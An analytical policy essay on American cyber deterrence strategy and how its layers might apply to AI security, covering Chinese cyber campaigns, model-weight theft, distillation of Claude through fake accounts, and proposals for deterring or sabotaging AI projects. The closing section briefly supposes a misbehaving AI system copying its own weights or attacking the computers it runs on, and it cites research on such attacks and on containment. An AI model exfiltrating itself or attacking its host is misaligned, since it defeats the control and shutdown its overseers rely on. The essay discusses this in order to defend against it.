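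Attribution has improved too. Jaikaran thought it was "no longer the barrier it used to be", because American agencies were naming individual hackers, working faster and publishing more of their evidence. FDD agrees that attribution is quicker and more regular, but still wants a standard process. By 2022 the greater weakness was in deciding how to respond once an attack had been attributed. The European Union had published a list of possible responses, graded by how confident a government was about the culprit, and the United States had no public equivalent. American signals have remained uneven. In early 2025 the press reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered Cyber Command to pause offensive operations against Russia. The Pentagon denied it, but a rival still had little basis for judging whether Washington would retaliate.

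### The record of attacks

Two Chinese campaigns are the most serious evidence against the strategy. Volt Typhoon, a group of state hackers, gained access to American critical infrastructure, apparently to be able to disrupt it in a conflict. Salt Typhoon broke into telecommunications companies to spy. According to FDD, major providers learned of the Salt Typhoon breach from the media before federal agencies alerted them. The Commission's shared data system was supposed to prevent this kind of failure. Nearly two years later, two senior senators proposed a government-industry group to write voluntary security practices for the sector (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

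Ferren, Segal and Doshi concluded in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, that American efforts to deter China's cyberattacks "have not changed its behavior". They found that offensive operations had disrupted individual campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity, and they describe dormant Chinese access to water, energy, telecommunications and transport systems. Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency was more positive in July 2025, saying that the FBI and private companies had kept Chinese hackers from maintaining access to some infrastructure networks. Both accounts can be true, because Walter was talking about specific networks and Ferren and colleagues about the whole country.

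These cases test different parts of the strategy. Salt Typhoon was espionage, which Rovner placed outside deterrence theory and which the United States also conducts on foreign networks, so it mostly shows that denial failed. Volt Typhoon is more troubling because it threatens the infrastructure the Commission most wanted to protect. American threats did not stop China from preparing an attack. They may be helping to stop it from carrying one out, or Beijing may have had no reason to use its access yet.

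AI has since made attacks cheaper. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

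The number of attacks depends on how easy they are as well as on deterrence, so continuing attacks do not by themselves show that deterrence has failed. FDD, however, writes that they indicate that adversaries are not bearing "sufficient costs". In the model of an attacker's choice, better denial and a higher chance of punishment together reduced the value of an attack to −5. If AI then cuts the cost of the operation from 15 to 5, the value rises to 5 and the attack is worth launching again. Attacks would increase even though the defences and penalties still made each one less attractive than it would have been without them.

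Counts also depend on what defenders notice and report, so a working incident-reporting law should raise the recorded total, at least at first. In a single total, a failed intrusion at a small firm counts the same as the loss of a regional power grid. Ferren and colleagues describe a Chinese build-up over the past decade, so some of the activity began before the strategy existed. Attacks that deterrence prevented never appear in the figures. The Commission proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics that could at least have provided consistent figures, but Congress has not created it.

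The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *March 2020 CSC Report* (2020) set the goal of a "reduced probability and impact of cyberattacks of significant consequence". Defenders of the strategy can also fairly cite that goal in reply to anyone who points to the volume of ransomware or spying, but they have a much weaker case for claiming that the strategy achieved it. Attacks of that severity are rare, so a few years without one prove little, and fear of an American military response might have prevented them without any help from the Commission. Volt Typhoon also suggests that the potential impact of a future attack has grown.

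The evidence is better for defence than for deterrence. After the military invested in the security of its networks in Guam, it recorded 32% fewer vulnerabilities and 52% less "anomalous behavior", according to FDD. CISA also helped take exposed devices offline. These results suggest that some denial measures work, but it is unknown whether they have persuaded any foreign government to attack less.

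### Where American strategy stands now

The White House released the current national strategy, *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), on March 6, 2026. The first of its six pillars is "Shape Adversary Behavior". The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes this pillar as mirroring layered cyber deterrence, although the White House's strategy doesn't mention the Commission.

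The administration's strategy partly resembles the Commission's. The administration intends to use all instruments of national power to raise the costs of aggression, and says it will not confine its responses to cyberspace. It also plans to strengthen critical infrastructure, deny adversaries initial access and recover quickly from incidents, so all three layers are present in some form. But the Commission's first layer consisted mainly of norms and coalitions, while the strategy's similarly named pillar begins with offensive and defensive cyber operations and with disrupting adversaries before they break in. The strategy mentions norms briefly elsewhere and uses the word "deter" once, in a passage about using AI tools to protect federal networks.

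The administration's emphasis is therefore closer to persistent engagement, with a good deal of punishment added. Of the Commission's four conditions for deterrence, it pays most attention to credibility, citing its seizure of $15 billion from online scammers and the role of cyber operations in military action against Iran and Venezuela. It doesn't specify which acts would bring which consequences, or what a state would gain by holding back. Healey and Snyder doubt that such disruption will produce lasting stability, even where it harms its targets.

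The administration has moved away from the Commission on regulation. It wants to reduce the burden of cybersecurity rules, and it mentions liability only to promise to "address" it. Ferren and colleagues instead want liability for vendors that ship insecure products and mandatory minimum standards for critical sectors. They also propose rebuilding federal capacity and creating a national system for sharing threat information in real time. Much of this repeats what the Commission asked for in 2020, which suggests how much remained undone.

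The largest departure is the role of companies. The Commission mostly wanted them to defend themselves and share information, whereas the White House wants to give them incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". In March the Congressional Research Service listed questions this raised, including how the government would vet the companies, who would approve their targets and whether they would be protected from lawsuits. By September Cairncross was publicly defending a programme for private-sector hacking, arguing that letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). Such a programme could considerably increase the number of operations against criminals. It could also make states harder to deter, because a foreign government may not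 be able to tell a company's operation from an official one, and Washington would have to restrain both to show that it was holding back.

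## What do proposals for AI security take from the strategy, and what does not carry over?

Proposals for AI security take most of their content from two of the Commission's layers, denying benefits and imposing costs. They rarely mention the Commission, and the most explicit tribute to it came from a senator whose bill is about jobs.

### Copying the commission

On March 11, 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create an Economy of the Future Commission. *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban* (Rundle, 2026) reports that Warner likened it to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section-by-Section*, from Warner's office, lists the clauses that the bill replicates from section 1652, which created the Solarium Commission. These clauses cover appointments,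 meetings, powers, staff and pay.

Congressional leaders would choose ten members of the new body, four of them serving legislators. Deputy secretaries from four departments would also sit on it, but without a vote. This partly answers the objection that some members of the earlier commission were judging policies they helped to run. The new body would have $5.25 million and 13 months to report.

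The Economy of the Future Commission's duties would be entirely different from the Solarium Commission's. It would recommend laws on employment, education, the social safety net and taxation as AI changes the economy, and nothing in its mandate concerns foreign theft or sabotage. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026). A House companion went to five committees in April, according to LegiScan's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026). Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

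*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a commission with a focus closer to security. It would consider what developers owe the public, how they should share information with the government and which alliances are most urgent, and it would make its first report within six months. Baird's precedents were the 9/11 Commission and a post-Cold War review of the intelligence agencies. No prominent proposal for AI security appears to name the Cyberspace Solarium Commission as its model.

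### Two plans that resemble the strategy

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop they held, where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects by importance. A national strategy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets scored highest, at 46.89, just ahead of sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, at 46.75. A later heading ranks the deterrence strategy tenth, but this looks like a mistake, since the summary tables and detailed scores all put it first.

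The lead is also fragile because it depends on how the votes were weighted. The experts used a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one top mark counts as much as ten of the next mark down. So few people voted that the individual votes can be worked out from the average. Nine experts must have scored the deterrence strategy, giving it four fives, two fours, two threes and a two. On the original scale that averages 4.0, behind at least five other projects, including intelligence sharing at 4.3. The experts also disagreed more about the deterrence strategy than about any other project in the top ten, so although several clearly think it vital, there is no consensus.

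The strategy scored poorly on cost-effectiveness, with 0.18 against 2.29 for a public library of security guidance. The researchers calculated this score by dividing importance by the effort required, then by the number of existing efforts plus one.

Gekker and colleagues want the government to write two versions of the strategy. A detailed, largely classified framework would guide agencies' decisions, while a shorter, deliberately vaguer declaration would set adversaries' expectations. Outside researchers could begin by working out graduated responses, so that officials would know roughly how stealing model weights compares with sabotaging a data centre or coercing an employee. The government would not publish a fixed penalty for each act.

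This is a compromise between the Commission's demand for clear consequences and governments' preference for flexibility. It doesn't solve the problem Fischerkeller and Harknett raised about American cyber policy, which is that vague threats invite small probes. A declaration could reduce this problem by stating precisely which acts are forbidden and leaving only the response vague.

Gekker and colleagues also warn of a "security dilemma", in which naming AI systems as strategic assets draws attention to both their value and their weakness. The term usually means that one state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe, so they arm in response. Both problems could arise here. China might see a programme to secure American AI as preparation for using it against China.

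Heiding and Inglis (2026), in *America's Endangered AI*, gave a fuller account of the defences. Inglis had served on the Commission, so the resemblance to its work is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the article never mentions it. They organised their proposals around chips, wires and humans:

- Chipmakers and cloud providers would track export-controlled chips, so that operators could shut down any that left authorised control.
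- Companies would monitor outgoing data for stolen weights. To detect tampering cheaply, they could rerun a small sample of a model's interactions on an isolated system and compare the answers.
- No employee could reach the most sensitive weights alone. Anthropic reportedly requires several people with separate keys to approve access.

Heiding and Inglis want Congress to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with binding minimum controls and mandatory incident reports to CISA. They also want the US government to declare large-scale theft of AI intellectual property a strategic attack. The government would respond to such theft with sanctions, tighter export controls, prosecutions and, if necessary, cyber operations against the adversary's infrastructure.

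| Part of the Commission's strategy | Gekker and colleagues | Heiding and Inglis |
|---|---|---|
| Government reform | A process across agencies, since no office owns the problem | More authority for CISA; a new AI Assistance Office |
| Shape behaviour | Very little | Very little |
| Deny benefits | Protected hardware, staff vetting, shared intelligence | Controls on chips, data flows and insiders |
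| Impose costs | Graduated responses, mostly classified | Declared penalties for large-scale theft |
| Cites the Commission? | Not among its references | No |

Proposals for AI security almost entirely omit the shaping layer. Heiding and Inglis borrow ideas from Britain, Singapore and Australia about organising defence at home, but they don't propose a coalition to enforce rules against stealing AI. Gekker and colleagues mention diplomatic consequences mainly as a penalty. The Commission expected allies to make penalties heavier and attribution more convincing, and a purely American threat lacks both advantages.

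Heiding and Inglis argue that failed deterrence encouraged further theft, citing a catalogue of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. The catalogue is good evidence that American defences were poor but, like any count of attacks, weaker evidence about whether threats had any effect.

### Distillation and the penalties held back

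The United States has already had an opportunity to impose costs for taking AI capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of distilling its model Claude on a large scale. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it is common and often legitimate. The companies had sent Claude more than 16 million queries through more than 24,000 fake accounts. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

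Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argued that technical defences could not change the companies' incentives, because they gained a great deal and risked almost nothing. It recommended escalating in phases. The Commerce Department would first put the three companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the firms named on it. Washington would then sanction the individuals and proxy services behind the fraudulent accounts. The president would block the companies' own assets only if they continued. At each step Washington would tell the companies how to get relief, which corresponds to the Commission's condition that a target needs assurance it will be better off if it stops.

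Benjamin Jensen, the Commission's lead writer, told Congress in May 2025 that it should criminalize intentional distillation that violates a company's terms of service.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes two official steps that followed in April. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the attackers, who would go on a public list. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to block their assets. The next day the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. The White House promised to share information with American companies and to "explore" ways to hold the culprits accountable. The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal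 message the day after that.

Just Security defended the discretion in both texts, arguing that a president who can postpone sanctions can bargain with them. That argument is sound, but discretion also makes the threat only as credible as the administration's willingness to use it, and the record since April is not encouraging. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA publicly named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the original three (Santage, 2026, *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models*). By the middle of October the government had still put nobody on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou,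 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

Washington managed attribution, which many people had expected to be the hard part, but then hesitated over the penalty. Beijing can retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and broad sanctions would also hurt American companies that build on Chinese models.

Z.AI complicates the argument for listing. The Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu AI, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Twenty months later, it was among the companies accused of distillation. This doesn't prove that listing is useless, because Z.AI could not have escaped the penalty by giving up distillation. But the department can't deter a company by threatening a listing that already applies.

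Denial seems to have had more effect. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation with Claude, which had helped distillers extract its reasoning. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in November tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic and new American rules on overseas data centres were delaying releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

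It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from the blocks and how much from the chip rules. Neither is much of a deterrent in the Commission's sense. The chip rules restrict Chinese companies whether or not they distil, so they give those companies no reason to stop distilling. The rules may still be worthwhile for slowing a competitor, which is how an advocate of persistent engagement would probably defend them.

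### Threatening the project instead of the thief

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use deterrence for a different purpose, which is to stop a state from racing to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others. Their answer is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals threaten to sabotage any such attempt, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position.

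The Commission wanted to make American systems harder to attack, but this scheme works only if every leading AI project, including America's, stays vulnerable to attack. The scheme is also closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment, because the threatened sabotage would stop the project rather than impose an unrelated penalty.

The main objection is that a state can't enforce a limit if it can't tell when a rival has crossed it. Researchers may make a decisive advance inside a company without any visible change at its data centres, and a rival might miss it or attack over a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should spell out the steps of escalation in advance and give each other more insight into their data centres. This would help with false alarms, but it requires considerable openness between governments that compete because they distrust each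 other. It also conflicts with the two defensive plans, because the better a company protects its models from spies, the less a rival knows about how close the company is to the limit.

### When the prize is ten times larger

In the earlier model of an attacker's choice, improved defences and likelier punishment reduced the value of an attack with a benefit of 100 to −5. Suppose the target is instead a frontier model whose stolen weights are worth ten times as much, so that B = 1,000. If the penalty stays at 100, with p = 0.3, C = 15, q = 0.2 and R = 0 as before, the theft is worth 300 − 15 − 20 = 265 to the attacker.

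| What the defender changes | What it takes to deter the theft |
|---|---|
| Only the penalty, K | K above 1,425 |
| Only the chance of success, p | p below 3.5% |
| Only the chance of punishment, q | Impossible: the theft is still worth 185 when punishment is certain |
| The penalty and the chance of success | With K = 500, p below 11.5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the prize is very large. Penalties of the usual size barely matter, and a government that won't put DeepSeek on a trade list is unlikely to impose a penalty fourteen times larger. Deterrence then has to depend mostly on denial, which must be extremely good.

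The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. It also notes that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because a spy who had copied a model would have good reason to hide the theft.

Unlike most cyberattacks, the theft of model weights also cannot be reversed. Companies could rebuild their networks after NotPetya, and the Commission's plans for restarting the economy would reduce the benefit (B) to an attacker who wanted lasting disruption, but no recovery plan can retrieve a copied file. The attacker needs to succeed only once, and an undeterred attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 3.5% chance of success, has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Distillation gives the defender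 more chances because the copier has to return for each new model. A penalty that the US government would lift for good behaviour could therefore still influence the copier's next campaign.

The size of B depends on what the thief could have had without stealing. Just Security reported in March that Chinese models, many of them free to download, had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Stealing a released model may therefore save a Chinese company only months of work. If that is worth less than about 117, the original defences and penalties are enough. An unreleased model could be worth far more, so a sensible policy would save the most expensive protection for unreleased models and the research methods behind them.

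### Owners, evidence and rules

Private companies own most of what AI security has to protect, much as they did in the Commission's case. The Commission's proposals had to reach thousands of utilities, hospitals and banks, while only a handful of companies hold the most valuable model weights, which makes it easier to agree on standards and share warnings. These companies want to protect their investments, but a theft could harm the country much more than it harms the owner. That difference is the argument for public money or binding rules, though Congress has been slower to adopt binding rules than the Commission's other recommendations.

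AI companies are also competitors, and Just Security reports that they shared little information on distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. It suggests that the government issue a statement like its 2014 one on sharing cybersecurity information, which reassured companies that narrow exchanges of this kind were legitimate.

Distillation is easier to attribute than covert theft because the distiller has to send millions of requests to its target, which keeps the logs. Even so, the public record doesn't establish how much distillation contributed to any Chinese company's models, which matters for deciding how large a penalty would be proportionate. Gekker and colleagues think the government can usually identify who stole a model's weights but will find it harder to prove the case publicly. A thief could also run the stolen model in secret or train it further, leaving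 little outside evidence of the theft. In that case, q in the deterrence model would be well below 0.2.

The shaping layer transfers worst. Norms against attacking hospitals or payment systems appeal to states that have their own hospitals and banks to protect. A norm against taking AI capabilities would mostly protect the current leader, and Chinese officials can point out that American companies trained their models on material scraped from the internet, often without permission. A norm against sabotaging data centres would be more balanced, but it is hard to promote while influential Americans recommend threatening such sabotage. Baird suggests a better starting point by noting that China has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI. The two countries might be able to reach an agreement on that danger even if they can't reach one on theft.

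### When there is nobody to deter

Layered cyber deterrence assumes an adversary who weighs gains against losses. An engineer who accidentally leaves a model's weights on an open server isn't making that calculation, so neither sanctions nor an indictment would have prevented the mistake. The same is true of a misbehaving AI system that copies its own weights or attacks the computers it runs on. No government can freeze its assets, and nobody has shown that it would respond to a threat as a ministry or a company might.

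Some defensive measures work regardless of who or what causes the loss. Requiring several people to approve access to the weights can stop a spy, a careless employee or an AI agent using one employee's credentials, and monitoring outgoing data could catch all three. Gekker and colleagues include projects aimed specifically at AI systems, such as limiting what agents may do, proving mathematically that a model can't copy itself out, and studying how a model might attack its own host. The last of these ranked among the most cost-effective projects, at 0.65, well ahead of the deterrence strategy.

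These defences need some adjustment because an AI system may already be inside the network and have legitimate access to the tools it misuses. A perimeter built to keep out foreign hackers would do little to stop it, so companies would also have to restrict their own models' permissions and be able to shut them down.
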